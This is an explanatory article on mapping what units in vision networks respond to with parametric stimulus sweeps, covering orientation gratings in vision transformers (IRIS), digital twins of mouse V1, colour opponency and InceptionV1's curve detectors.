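# Mapping what units in vision networks respond to with parametric synthetic stimuli

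## How a stimulus sweep measures a unit's preferences

A vision network is a computer program that takes in an image and produces an output such as the name of the object in it. The network consists of layers of arithmetic elements called units, and training on a large collection of images sets the numbers that govern each unit. Since no programmer assigns a unit its task, researchers have to find out by experiment what it responds to. One way is to generate images from a formula, changing one or two quantities step by step, and record the unit's output for each image. This is a parametric sweep, and the set of images is a stimulus family, such as striped patterns at different angles or arcs of different radius. A sweep over one quantity gives a tuning curve, while a sweep over two or more gives a response landscape, which researchers usually draw as a heat map. Either one shows the preferred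 stimulus, which is the member of the family with the strongest response, and how quickly the response drops on either side of it. It can also show invariance, which means that the response, or the unit's order of preference among stimuli, stays the same when some property of the image changes.

Stimulus sweeps come from the physiology of vision. Hubel (1981), in *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, described how he and Torsten Wiesel spent about a month in 1958 projecting small spots and rings of light into the eyes of anaesthetised cats, without getting a response from the single neurons they were recording in the primary visual cortex (V1, the first cortical area for form). Then one neuron fired rapidly as they slid a glass slide with a black dot into the apparatus. It was responding to the faint straight shadow that the slide's edge cast on the retina, not to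 the dot, and only when the shadow was within one narrow range of orientations. Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, published the first full paper on this work, and bars at different angles became a standard test for V1. Studying areas further along the visual pathway required more complex stimuli. Pasupathy and Connor (2001), in *Shape Representation in Area V4*, tested 109 neurons in V4, a middle area, with several hundred closed shapes that combined convex and concave pieces of outline. Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, showed those shapes to AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The month of failed spots shows the method's main weakness, which is that a sweep can only find a preference that its stimulus family contains.

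### Units, activations and receptive fields

A colour image reaches the network as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel. In a convolutional network, a unit in the first layer reads a small square window of that grid. It multiplies each number *x* in the window by a weight *w*, adds up the products, and adds a constant *b*:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*

*a* = max(0, *z*)

Here *z* is the pre-activation and *a* is the activation, the unit's output. The activation is zero whenever *z* is negative, so an image that only just fails to excite the unit and an image that strongly suppresses it both give *a* = 0. Experimenters therefore often record *z* as well.

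A unit's weights form its kernel, and a convolutional network applies each kernel at regular intervals across the image. AlexNet's first layer has 96 kernels, each 11 pixels square and three colours deep, and applies each one at every point of a 55 × 55 grid. That makes 290,400 units but only 96 different computations. Across the network, Pospisil and colleagues counted more than 1.5 million units, of which 22,096 were distinct. In the convolutional layers, they tested only the unit at the centre of each kernel's grid. Testing at the centre also avoids the border, where a unit's window can extend past the edge of the image and the network fills in zeros. The outputs of one kernel make up a feature map, or channel, and researchers who write about "unit 113" of a layer generally mean the whole channel.

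Each convolutional layer after the first reads windows of the previous layer's output, so the part of the image that can affect a unit, its receptive field, grows with depth. In AlexNet, whose input is 227 pixels wide, the wiring limits the receptive field to a width of 11 pixels in the first layer and 163 in the fifth, while each unit in the last three layers can be affected by the entire image. To measure each pixel's actual influence within these limits, *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* (2020) computed the gradient of a unit's output at a blank image, which is how much the output changes when each pixel changes slightly. Pospisil and colleagues instead used a method from physiology, moving their shapes sideways two pixels at a time and noting where the output differed from its value for an empty background.

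It is less clear what should count as a unit in a vision transformer, the design that now dominates image encoding. A transformer cuts the image into square patches, commonly 14 or 16 pixels wide, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. In each block of the network, an attention step mixes information between tokens, and a small network called an MLP processes every token separately with the same weights. Both add their results to a running list called the residual stream. Attention can reach across the image from the first block, so a unit's receptive field may cover the whole image, and the copy of a unit at a central token can't stand in exactly for the copies at other tokens.

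In *IRIS*, Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) tried three definitions of a unit. The first treats each coordinate of the residual stream as a unit. This assumes little, but one could rotate the stream's coordinates without changing what the network computes, so no single coordinate is special. The second uses the units inside the MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each number separately and so singles out each number as a unit. The third uses the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers use SAEs because many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, and a good SAE gives each of those things its own feature. Mohan and colleagues relied mainly on the SAE features, and under every definition they averaged the responses over all the patches.

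### From a hypothesis to a set of images

The experimenter starts with a guess about what a unit responds to. They might guess curves, for example, if the photographs that activate the unit most strongly all contain curved outlines. This guess determines the family of stimuli to test. Any family covers only a tiny part of the space of possible visual stimuli, which is effectively infinite, as *Measuring and Understanding Sensory Representations within Deep Networks* (2015) emphasises.

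The experimenter next chooses what to vary and what to hold fixed. A grating, a pattern of parallel light and dark stripes, has four obvious quantities to vary: orientation, spatial frequency (how many stripes fit into a given width), phase (how far the stripes shift sideways) and contrast. If two of these change together, the experimenter cannot tell which one changed the response. *Why Are Deep Representations Good Perceptual Quality Features?* (Tariq, Tursun and colleagues, 2018) isolates the effect of spatial frequency by fixing the contrast and replacing straight stripes with radially symmetric patterns, which contain all orientations equally at any frequency.

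Some stimulus parameters, such as a grating's phase, affect a unit's response even when the hypothesis isn't about them. Shifting a grating by half a cycle puts light stripes where dark ones were, which can completely change the response. Mohan and colleagues showed every grating at four phases and took the root mean square of the responses. Squaring makes a strongly negative value count as a strong response, which is reasonable for studying selectivity but would mislead anyone who wanted to know what excites the unit.

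The number of images in a sweep is the product of the number of values tested for each parameter. With 36 orientations, five spatial frequencies and four phases, Mohan and colleagues needed 720 images at a single contrast, and ten levels of contrast would have made it 7,200. One way to keep the measurements manageable is to take the parameters in sequence, as *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) did for digital twins of mouse V1, which are networks trained to predict how recorded brain cells respond to images so that experimenters can probe the network in place of the cells. It first measured the orientation curve, averaging over phase and spatial frequency. It then measured the spatial-frequency curve at the best orientation, and the phase and contrast curves at the best orientation and frequency. The resulting curves are easy to read, but they describe a unit fully only if its preferences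 are more or less independent of each other. If a unit's best angle depends on the width of the stripes, the curves show only one slice of how it responds to combinations of the two.

The steps also have to be smaller than the width of the peak. If a unit's response to orientation follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3° and the images are 20° apart, the true peak may lie 10° from the nearest image. The response to that image is exp(−10² / (2 × 3²)), or 0.4 per cent of the maximum, so the unit will look unresponsive. With images 5° apart, the peak is at most 2.5° from an image, and the largest measured response is at least 71 per cent of the maximum. Mohan and colleagues used steps of 5°. They took tuning curves that fall to half their height 15° to 40° from the peak as typical of V1, and for the narrowest of these curves the largest measured response is at most about 2 per cent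 below the peak. Fine steps also help when a unit has several peaks, because a coarse sweep could easily detect one and miss the rest. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) found that units in convolutional networks typically had several peaks when an object rotated, whereas most neurons in IT, a late visual area, had a single narrow one for the same kind of object.

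The range of the sweep matters as much as the spacing. Mohan and colleagues capped the spatial frequency below the Nyquist limit for patches, above which sampling once per patch would make fine stripes look like coarser ones. For 16-pixel patches, their formula gives a cap of six cycles across the image. But each token is initially computed from all the pixels in its patch, so a unit could well respond best to finer stripes, and this sweep would miss that preference.

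### Drawing, recording and plotting

If a shape is larger than a unit's receptive field, the unit receives only part of it. Pospisil and colleagues made their largest shape 32 pixels wide, which fits within the receptive fields of every layer from the second onwards and leaves room to move the shape. They excluded the first layer because its 11-pixel windows would have shown only fragments of the outlines. *On the Level Sets and Invariance of Neural Tuning Landscapes* (2022) describes the alternative of measuring each unit's receptive field and resizing the image to fit it, much as physiologists scale stimuli to a neuron's receptive field. This lets every unit receive the whole figure, but the absolute size then differs from unit to unit, so layers are harder to compare than with a fixed size.

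Position also matters. A small shape should be centred on the receptive field of the copy being tested. Tariq and colleagues instead averaged a channel's output over all its positions, which works for a pattern that covers the whole image. For a small shape, that average would mix copies centred on the shape with copies whose receptive fields cover only part of it. Contrast was less of a problem in AlexNet. Pospisil and colleagues dimmed their shapes and found that the responses changed little, because the network has layers that normalise its activations.

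A program that paints every pixel either black or white turns a slanted line into a staircase, and each step adds a tiny vertical edge that is not in the formula. The number of steps changes with orientation. A line tilted by 5° from the horizontal has a step about every 11 pixels, a line at 45° has one at every pixel, and a line at 0° has none. In an orientation sweep, a unit that responds to the steps can therefore appear to be tuned to the angle of the line. To avoid this, the program can use anti-aliasing, which means drawing the line at several times the final size and then averaging down, so that pixels on the border take intermediate greys.

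The drawings must be preprocessed in the same way as the network's training photographs, with the same image size, colour channel order, pixel range and mean subtraction. Mistakes here are hard to notice because the network still produces responses when its input is wrong. If the network was trained on pixel values from 0 to 255 and the experimenter supplies values from 0 to 1, every drawing loses nearly all its contrast and the tuning curves come out flat. Pospisil and colleagues placed white shapes of value 255 on a black background of 0, in a 227 × 227 pixel frame, to match the size and brightness range of AlexNet's training images.

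Recording is easy because an artificial network such as AlexNet always gives the same output for the same image, so each image needs to be shown only once. The V4 recordings typically took three to five repeats of each shape to average out variability in the neurons' responses.

A raw activation is hard to interpret by itself, because a value of 50 may be enormous for one unit and ordinary for another. Experimenters commonly compare it with the unit's responses to natural images. They run a large set of photographs through the network, compute the mean *m* and standard deviation *s* of the unit's activations, and report each response *a* to a drawing as (*a* − *m*) / *s*. A value of 10 means that the drawing drove the unit ten standard deviations above its average for photographs. Such high values are less rare than a bell curve would suggest, because a unit's activations are often zero for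 most photographs, with a long tail of rare high values. If the tail is exponential, roughly one value in 60,000 lies at least ten standard deviations above the mean, compared with fewer than one in 10²³ for a bell curve.

The last step is to plot the responses as a curve or heat map, and often to reduce them to a single selectivity index. A network's architecture and the choice of stimuli can create some tuning without training, so only tuning beyond what an untrained network shows can count as learned. Pospisil and colleagues and Mohan and colleagues therefore both repeated their measurements on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights.

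### Sweeps beside other evidence

Two other techniques address the same question without requiring a guess in advance. Feature visualisation starts from random noise and repeatedly makes small changes to the pixels, each calculated to raise the unit's activation. The final image can contain things that nobody had thought of drawing. It is also causal evidence, because the optimisation adds what raises the activation, not what merely tends to accompany the feature in photographs. But the image shows only what produces an extreme response, not how fast the response falls as the feature tilts or bends, or what excites the unit at half strength. The process can also find one kind of image that strongly excites the unit and miss a second, unrelated kind, and its outcome depends partly on the constraints that researchers add to keep the image legible.

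Dataset examples are natural images that researchers sort or sample by activation. They show what the unit responds to in the kind of image the network was built for, and a sample that includes weak and moderate activations can reveal a second feature that is not apparent from the strongest images. But photographs differ in many ways at once. If the twenty strongest images all show bicycles, the unit may be responding to the round rims, the spokes, or the road surface. Photographs also lack labels for angle and radius, and some combinations of the two may rarely occur.

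A sweep can show whether the unit responds to a bicycle wheel's rim or its spokes, because the experimenter can draw each without the other. It also provides measurements that the other two methods lack, such as tuning width in degrees or tolerance for changes in colour. However, a sweep only measures responses to stimuli within its family. A polysemantic unit that responds to both arcs and dog fur will give a clean tuning curve for arcs, with no sign of its response to fur.

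A sweep can mislead even about a feature it picks up. Pospisil and colleagues found a unit in AlexNet's second convolutional layer whose responses to closed shapes fitted a preference for a sharp point towards the upper left. But the photographs that produced its strongest responses contained lines at one orientation. The shapes with a point at the upper left had long contours at that same orientation, which was enough to explain the unit's strong responses to them. A sweep of plain lines would probably have led directly to this simpler description.

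## Gratings that vary in orientation, spatial frequency and colour

A grating is one of the simplest images with an orientation, so it is a standard stimulus for measuring orientation tuning in brains and networks. Convolutional networks reliably develop units tuned to oriented edges in their early layers. Vision transformers might not, because nothing in their design favours small local filters. Mohan and colleagues built IRIS, a suite of grating measurements, to find out whether transformers develop orientation tuning, in which layers, and how it depends on training.

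### From 720 gratings to one tuning curve

Each IRIS image is a wave multiplied by a round spot that fades towards its edge:

*G*(*x*, *y*) = *c* · cos(2π*f* *x*′ + φ) · exp(−(*x*′² + *y*′²) / 2σ²)

*x*′ = (*x* − *x*₀) cos θ + (*y* − *y*₀) sin θ

*y*′ = −(*x* − *x*₀) sin θ + (*y* − *y*₀) cos θ

The spot is centred at (*x*₀, *y*₀) and has a width of σ. The wave has spatial frequency *f*, in cycles per image, phase φ and contrast *c*, which is always 1. Brightness varies along the direction θ, so the stripes run at right angles to it. The sum *x*′² + *y*′² is the squared distance from the centre, so the spot is round at every θ. An elongated spot would have its own orientation, and a unit could respond to its outline instead of the stripes.

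The five spatial frequencies rise in equal ratios from 1 to 0.75 × *P*/2 cycles per image, where *P* is the patch size in pixels. For 16-pixel patches, they are roughly 1, 1.6, 2.4, 3.8 and 6. The rule seems wrong for other patch sizes, because the sampling limit depends on how many patches fit across the image. A 224-pixel image is 14 patches wide with 16-pixel patches, so the limit is 7 cycles. With 32-pixel patches it is only 7 patches wide, so the limit is 3.5 cycles, but the printed rule gives a maximum of 12. If the code follows the rule, some gratings for the study's one 32-pixel model far exceeded the limit the rule was meant to keep them under.

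Taking the root mean square over the four phases removes the effect of phase completely if the response follows a sine wave. Suppose the response is *A* cos(φ − φ₀). Its squares at four phases a quarter of a cycle apart add up to 2*A*² for any φ₀, so the root mean square is always *A*/√2. A plain average of the four responses would be zero. However, IRIS averages over patches before squaring. Different patches cover different parts of the wave, so positive and negative responses can partly cancel. SAE features are never negative, so they don't cancel in this way, but raw coordinates of the residual stream may look less tuned than they are.

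After pooling, each unit has five orientation curves, one per spatial frequency. Mohan and colleagues keep the curve with the highest selectivity index rather than the one with the strongest response. This finds orientation tuning at whatever frequency it occurs, but the chosen curve may describe the unit at a frequency that barely excites it.

Of the three kinds of unit that Mohan and colleagues tried, those inside the MLP are useful for following a network through training, because each one keeps its identity from one checkpoint to the next. Their main measure for counting selective units in finished networks uses SAE features, and a later section describes the same approach for curves in InceptionV1. Mohan and colleagues trained a separate SAE with 2,048 features for every block of every network, on activations from 256 photographs. They first rotated each photograph by a random angle,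 because photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than oblique ones, which could have biased the features. The training set is small, with about 50,000 token vectors for 16-pixel patches, so an SAE could easily miss something that appears in only a few photographs.

### Selectivity and tuning width in a single unit

The orientation selectivity index (OSI) treats each response as an arrow. The arrow's length is the response *r*, and its direction is twice the grating's orientation. Doubling the angle makes 0° and 180°, which are the same orientation, point the same way, while orientations at right angles point in opposite directions and cancel. The index is the length of the summed arrows divided by the sum of their lengths:

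OSI = |Σ *r*(θ) e^(2*i*θ)| / Σ *r*(θ)

Suppose a unit responds with 1, 4, 1 and 0 to gratings at 0°, 45°, 90° and 135°. The doubled angles are 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°. The two responses of 1 cancel, which leaves an arrow of length 4 at 90°. Dividing by the total response of 6 gives an index of 0.67, and halving the arrow's angle gives a preferred orientation of 45°.

A unit that responds at only one orientation has an index of 1, and a smooth cosine-shaped curve that falls to zero has an index of 0.5. Two equal, narrow peaks at right angles give an index of 0, even though orientation strongly affects the unit's response. The index also does not reflect how much the response varies relative to its overall level, because IRIS first subtracts the smallest response on the curve from all the others. If the unit above responded with 101, 104, 101 and 100, it would still score 0.67. Mohan and colleagues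 justify the subtraction by noting that activations can be negative. The responses here are root mean squares, which are never negative, so the subtraction only removes the constant part of the response.

Even an untuned unit can have a fairly high index by chance, especially when one picks the best of five curves. The shuffle test measures how high. It randomly reassigns the 36 responses on each curve to different orientations, computes the index at all five frequencies, and keeps the highest. After *B* shuffles, the p-value is

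*p* = (1 + number of shuffles with an index at least as high as the real one) / (*B* + 1)

A unit counts as selective if *p* is below 0.05. The test has to repeat the choice of frequency because the real index is also the highest of five. If each untuned curve has a 5 per cent chance of passing, and the five curves are independent, the best of them passes with probability 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23 per cent. The share of units that pass the full test is the orientation recruitment score (ORS).

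A unit can pass the test with only a weak preference. The network's responses contain no noise, and gratings 5° apart look much alike, so many units' responses change smoothly with angle. Shuffling destroys this smoothness. A cosine-shaped curve has an index of 0.5 however small its amplitude, whereas random orderings of the same 36 values typically give about 0.12. ORS therefore counts units whose responses vary smoothly with orientation, even slightly, which makes the comparison with an untrained network essential.

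For the units that pass, IRIS measures the sharpness of tuning by fitting a von Mises function, the equivalent of a bell curve for angles:

*r*(θ) = *b* + *A* exp(κ[cos 2(θ − θ₀) − 1])

Here *b* is the floor, *A* the height above it, θ₀ the preferred orientation, and κ the concentration, which is larger for narrower curves. The response is halfway between *b* and the peak when the exponential equals ½. Solving for the angle gives the half-width at half-maximum:

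*h* = ½ arccos(1 − ln 2 / κ)

With κ = 2, the expression in brackets is 0.653 and its arccosine is 49.2°, so the half-width is 24.6°. This is within the V1 range of 15° to 40°.

They state that the formula works only for κ of at least ln 2, or 0.69, and they assign a half-width of 90° to any unit below that. The correct limit is half as large, (ln 2)/2 or 0.35, because the formula's arccosine exists as long as its argument is at least −1. At that limit, the response to the worst orientation is half the peak's height above the floor, so flatter curves never fall to half. Units with κ between 0.35 and 0.69 have real half-widths between 45° and 90°. A unit with κ = 0.6, for example, has a half-width of about 50°, but they would assign it 90°. The error could inflate the average width in a layer with many broadly tuned units, but it can't move a unit into or out of the V1 range, and Mohan and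 colleagues describe broadly tuned units as rare.

### Orientation in a whole layer

Single-unit measures can miss how a layer represents orientation. Many weakly tuned units can together specify an orientation precisely, and the tuning of single coordinates in the residual stream depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. IRIS therefore also includes a population measure, the representational similarity score (RSS). For each grating, it averages the raw activations over patches to obtain one vector. It then computes the dissimilarity of each pair of gratings as one minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. The RSS is the correlation between these dissimilarities and the differences in orientation, which are scaled from 0 (equal) to 1 (perpendicular). A high RSS means that gratings of similar orientation produce similar activity, even when their phase and frequency differ. The score doesn't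 depend on the choice of axes, because rotating the coordinates leaves every cosine similarity unchanged.

A layer with a low RSS can still carry information about orientation, even though orientation no longer dominates the differences between its activity patterns. Mohan and colleagues trained a linear decoder to recover orientation from the same vectors, and its cross-validated score (the share of variance explained) was above 95 per cent in every network and layer they probed, including layers where RSS had already fallen. The decoding task was fairly easy, since every orientation in the test set also appeared in the training set, in gratings with a different phase or frequency.

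### Training task, size and time

The main comparison uses public transformers with 24 blocks and about 300 million parameters. OpenCLIP learned to match images with captions, DeiT III to classify labelled images, MAE to fill in hidden patches, and AIMv2 to predict an image piece by piece. DINOv2 and its successor DINOv3 learned by self-distillation, in which one copy of a network predicts the output of another copy that receives a different view of the same image.

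In most of these networks, RSS rises in the early blocks and then falls, but where it falls varies widely. It stays high until about 60 per cent of the way through the DINO networks, collapses within the first 10 per cent of AIMv2, and is still rising at the last block of MAE. The single-unit counts show a similar pattern. ORS is generally higher in early layers, AIMv2 loses its selective features first, and MAE keeps the most in its deep layers. Tuning width differs less between networks, and half-widths are mostly in the V1 range. DINOv3 has more selective features than DINOv2, but they are more broadly tuned.

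Mohan and colleagues conclude that the training task affects orientation tuning more than the data or the architecture does. To separate data from task, they compared OpenCLIP with MetaCLIP, which was trained with the same loss function on a different set of captioned images. They also tested SigLIP 2, but it differs in its images, loss and patch size. These comparisons cover only networks trained on captions, so they can't show how much of the difference between, say, DINOv2 and AIMv2 comes from their training images. The ranking of causes is tentative because most of the tasks have only one network in the comparison.

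Model size had surprisingly little effect. Across models from 22 million to over a billion parameters, the RSS curves within each family nearly coincided when plotted against relative depth, except in AIMv2. The three AIMv2 versions all have 24 blocks and differ only in width, so Mohan and colleagues suggest that adding blocks preserves what a network encodes at each relative depth, while widening the blocks changes it. Their own list of models contradicts this. The small and base versions of DINOv2 both have 12 blocks, with 22 and 86 million parameters, and those of DeiT III also have 12 blocks, with parameter counts within a million of these. Both pairs differ only in width, yet their curves overlapped, so something else about AIMv2 must contribute to the change.

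Mohan and colleagues measured orientation tuning in the MLP units of a 32-block OpenCLIP model at its saved training checkpoints. The early layers reached their final selectivity very early in training. Early and middle layers ended up with more selective units than an untrained network, while deep layers gradually lost selectivity and finished below the untrained level. Even random weights produce some orientation tuning, and training redistributes it across depth. The finding suggests that each layer could be frozen once its tuning has settled, which would save computation, but Mohan and colleagues haven't tested whether this preserves performance.

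A different kind of network shows a similar timeline. In *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation*, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023) trained networks in which every unit has its own weights and a penalty pushes neighbouring units towards similar ones. They presented gratings at different angles and phases and recorded which angle each first-layer unit preferred. The preferences formed a smooth map, as they do in V1. The map was absent before training, appeared within a few epochs, and then stayed stable while classification accuracy continued to improve. Networks trained without the penalty did not develop one. These results concern how preferences are arranged across the layer, so they don't conflict with the finding that an untrained transformer already contains some tuned units.

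### Choosing where to start fine-tuning

People who adapt a pretrained transformer to a new task often freeze its early blocks and train the later ones, but finding the best block to start training from can take many runs. Mohan and colleagues argue for starting at the block where RSS peaks, which can be found using only a set of gratings, without any training.

They tested this on DINOv3 in three sizes and on MAE, AIMv2 and DeiT III, with nine tasks that included depth estimation, object detection and edge detection. For each task they tried nine starting depths with five random seeds. They adapted the later blocks with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to frozen weights, instead of changing all the weights in those blocks. RSS and average performance both peaked about a quarter of the way through the small and large DINOv3 networks, and about a tenth of the way through AIMv2. Across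 starting depths, the correlation between RSS and performance was 0.83, the highest for any measure they compared. The main text describes nine rival measures, but the appendix lists only nine including RSS.

MAE is hard to reconcile with this account. Its RSS rises all the way to the last block, so following the rule would mean adapting only that block. Yet Mohan and colleagues report that performance drops sharply when only the last few blocks are trainable, and that the two peaks coincide or nearly coincide in all six networks. The three DINOv3 networks provide weaker support than three independent confirmations would, because RSS curves within a family are almost identical at every size. The other three networks each come from a different family. The training set was also small, at 983 images from eight buildings, and Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that none of their comparisons between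 measures is a formal significance test.

Mohan and colleagues also link RSS to how useful a network is without any fine-tuning. They tested six frozen networks with simple decoders on nine standard tasks and gave each network an average score, where 1 would mean the best result on every task. DINOv3 scored 0.918 and AIMv2 0.227, in line with how long each one sustains its RSS. MAE and DeiT III had nearly equal scores, 0.362 and 0.375, despite very different RSS profiles. They suggest this is because MAE never progresses from orientation to more meaningful features. Despite its low average, AIMv2 tied for the best result in image retrieval. There are only six networks and they differ in many ways, so the pattern could easily have another cause.

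Mohan and colleagues state, among other limits, that synthetic gratings don't capture how networks process orientation in natural images. IRIS also measures only orientation so far, and they list spatial frequency, colour contrast and motion direction as features to add. Some features would need stimuli other than gratings, such as the paired textures that reveal units tuned to a change from high to low frequency. Other researchers have already used gratings to measure frequency and contrast tuning in convolutional networks, and plain colours to measure hue tuning.

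### Networks trained to predict mouse V1

The networks in IRIS learned from images, sometimes with captions or labels. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* examined digital twins, which were trained to predict the activity of V1 neurons in three freely moving mice from video of what the mice saw. Eight versions had the same training data and objective but different image encoders, including small versions of AlexNet and ResNet. Each encoder turned a video frame into 108 numbers, and the study treated each as a unit. A recurrent network then combined five frames to predict the neurons' next responses.

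The sweep used full-field gratings without the fading spot, at 16 orientations, 16 phases and eight spatial frequencies, for a total of 2,048 images at full contrast. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* used the same formula for the selectivity index as IRIS, but applied it to an orientation curve averaged over all phases and frequencies. Because the encoder's outputs can be negative, a unit whose response follows a sine wave as the stripes shift has an average of zero over phase at every orientation, however strongly it prefers one angle. The index then describes only what remains after the cancellation. Averaging over all eight frequencies could also dilute a unit's sharp tuning at one of them, whereas IRIS would select that one frequency. Index values from the two studies are therefore not comparable.

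The average index was about 0.30. A single bell-shaped peak gives at least 0.5 under this formula, so many units must have had curves of another shape, perhaps with several peaks or a dip at one orientation. The preferred spatial frequency averaged 0.126 cycles per pixel, or 0.084 cycles per degree of the mouse's visual field. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* describes both values as broadly compatible with recordings from mouse V1 but warns against matching individual units to neurons.

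The study also measured how well a linear decoder could sort gratings into eight orientation classes using all 108 outputs. Accuracy ranged from 41 to 78 per cent, against 12.5 per cent for guessing, and was generally higher in networks that predicted the neurons better (*r* = 0.79 across the eight encoders). But two encoders with almost the same prediction score, 0.527 and 0.533, reached 78 and 61 per cent. Average single-unit selectivity was only weakly related to decoding accuracy, with a correlation of 0.31, so here too, measuring single units and measuring the population lead to different conclusions about the same layer.

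The relation was stronger for contrast. The study used each unit's contrast curve to estimate the contrast at which the response reached half its maximum change. Networks in which this contrast was higher on average detected faint targets better (*r* = 0.83). *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* presents such correlations as descriptive because they come from eight encoders in one model family, none of them transformers.

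### Hue and opponency

A greyscale grating can't show whether a unit distinguishes red from green. *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning* used both greyscale gratings and plain colours, with one colour for each whole degree of the hue circle, at full saturation and medium lightness. It used the responses to look for opponency, a property known from the retina and visual cortex. A unit is opponent to a set of stimuli if some of them raise its response above a baseline, here its response to a black image, and others lower it below that baseline. The gratings test for spatial opponency and the colours test for colour opponency. A double-opponent unit has both. A unit is non-opponent if its response only rises above the baseline or only falls below it.

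One network in the study had four kernels in its second layer. One kernel's response stayed above the baseline for every grating and hue, with a peak at blue, so it was not opponent, although its gradient image suggested a centre of one colour and a surround of another. The hue sweep showed that the other three, which looked like greyscale edge filters, were colour opponent as well as spatially opponent.

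In these networks, two convolutional layers represent the retina, up to four more represent the visual cortex, and a final part classifies small photographs into ten categories. The second retinal layer is a bottleneck with between 1 and 32 kernels, loosely like the optic nerve, which has far fewer fibres than the retina has receptors. Ten networks were trained for each combination of bottleneck width and network depth. With narrow bottlenecks, nearly all units in the second retinal layer became both spatially and colour opponent, most units in the next layer were non-opponent, and opponency returned in the layer after that. With wide bottlenecks, the layers had similar proportions of each type. Narrow bottlenecks also led to simpler colour codes, in which units compared the red, green and blue input channels. Units in networks with wide bottlenecks more often preferred particular intermediate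 hues, such as orange-red.

Random networks with the same architecture never showed any opponency, and the study concludes that all of it is learned. This control is weaker than it seems, because the classification apparently uses activations after the network has set negative values to zero. If the constants *b* also start at zero, as they commonly do, a black image gives every unit an activation of zero. No stimulus can then produce a lower response, so opponency is impossible by definition. In a second control, networks given random weights with the same mean and variance as those of a trained network did show some opponency, though without the pattern across layers.

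Changing the training images gives better evidence that colour opponency is learned. Randomly shuffling the images' red, green and blue channels removed most colour opponency but left spatial opponency in place. Both classifications use the same black baseline, so a baseline problem can't easily explain why only one changed. In another experiment, rotating the hues of all training images by 90° shifted the preference of one group of units from orange-red to green, exactly 90° away, so that preference came from the colours in the photographs. The more common preferences stayed at the extremes of the red, green and blue channels, which suggests that the input format largely determines them.

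The effect of the bottleneck was less consistent on other datasets. In networks trained on larger photographs of scenes, the difference between layers appeared only with a single kernel in the bottleneck. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the difference was partial even in the narrowest networks, but those networks classified 5 to 20 per cent of the images correctly. In networks trained to recognise house numbers, a task in which colour is of little use, colour opponency was generally lower and rose only slightly as the bottleneck narrowed.

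## Drawn curves and the curve detectors of InceptionV1

Unlike a grating, a curve changes direction along its length, so drawing one takes at least two quantities, an orientation and a radius. Measuring a unit's response across a sweep of both gives a response landscape. The best-known landscapes come from InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier trained on ImageNet. Researchers at OpenAI studied it in the Circuits project, where they tried to explain the network one unit and one connection at a time. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) set out the project's aims and summarised the case that some units detect curves. The team expected a detailed study of these units to take a week, but spent months on it.

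The team chose curves because researchers disagreed about what units represent. Most accepted that the first layers contain edge detectors, but many doubted that later units respond to things people can name, such as ears or cars. They suspected that these units respond instead to a texture or something else that tends to accompany the object. Curves lie between the two cases. A program can easily draw them, and the units that respond to them are only a few layers from the image, so the team could also trace those units' connections back to the pixels.

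### Ten units and four claims

The curve units the team studied most closely are in layer mixed3b, or 3b for short. This layer follows three plain convolutional layers (conv2d0, conv2d1 and conv2d2) and layer 3a. From 3a onwards, each layer consists of parallel branches with different window sizes. Gorton (2024) notes in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* that the curve units of 3b are concentrated in the branch with 5 × 5 windows. These ten units respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each responds most strongly to a different orientation. A curve's orientation ranges over the full 360° because half a turn changes an upward bulge into a downward one, whereas a grating looks the same after half a turn.

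The team divided the claim that these units detect curves into four. *Causality* means that the curve itself excites the unit, not something that often appears with curves in photographs. *Generality* means that the unit responds to curves over a range of radii, colours, brightnesses and textures. *Purity* means that the unit has no second, unrelated function. *Family* means that the units together cover every orientation. A sweep of drawn curves gives direct evidence about generality and family, but little about purity.

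### Rotated photographs

The team first measured orientation tuning with photographs that strongly excited one of the ten units. They rotated each photograph in steps and recorded the responses of all ten. As the photograph turned, the first unit's response fell along a roughly bell-shaped curve while the next unit's response rose. Plotting all the units on one axis gives a joint tuning curve, a row of overlapping bumps.

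The team selected each photograph because it excited a particular unit, so that unit was bound to respond strongly at zero rotation. The other units didn't have to respond to the same photograph at different angles, so the fact that they did is good evidence that the ten units respond to rotated versions of one thing. The test can't show what that thing is, because rotating a photograph of a clock, for example, turns the rim, numerals and minute marks together. Rotation also leaves the radius of a curve unchanged, so the test doesn't measure how the units' responses depend on radius.

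### Reading the heat map of drawn arcs

Drawn arcs remove both limitations. The team varied the orientation and curvature of an arc and plotted each unit's response as a heat map. Orientation changes from left to right and radius increases from bottom to top, so arcs in the top rows are nearly straight and those in the bottom rows bend tightly. The team borrowed the approach from experiments on curve-selective neurons, as Pospisil and colleagues had done two years earlier when they found units in AlexNet that were tuned to the curvature of outlines, much like neurons in V4.

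A horizontal slice through the map is an orientation tuning curve for arcs of one radius, and a vertical slice shows how the response changes with radius at one orientation. The maps of the curve units show a triangle that is narrow at the top and wide at the bottom. A unit that responded to only one exact arc would produce a single bright spot, and one that responded to orientation but ignored radius would produce a vertical stripe. The brightest points in each curve unit's map lie at an orientation and curvature close to those in the unit's feature visualisation, with responses as high as 24 standard deviations above the average for ImageNet images.

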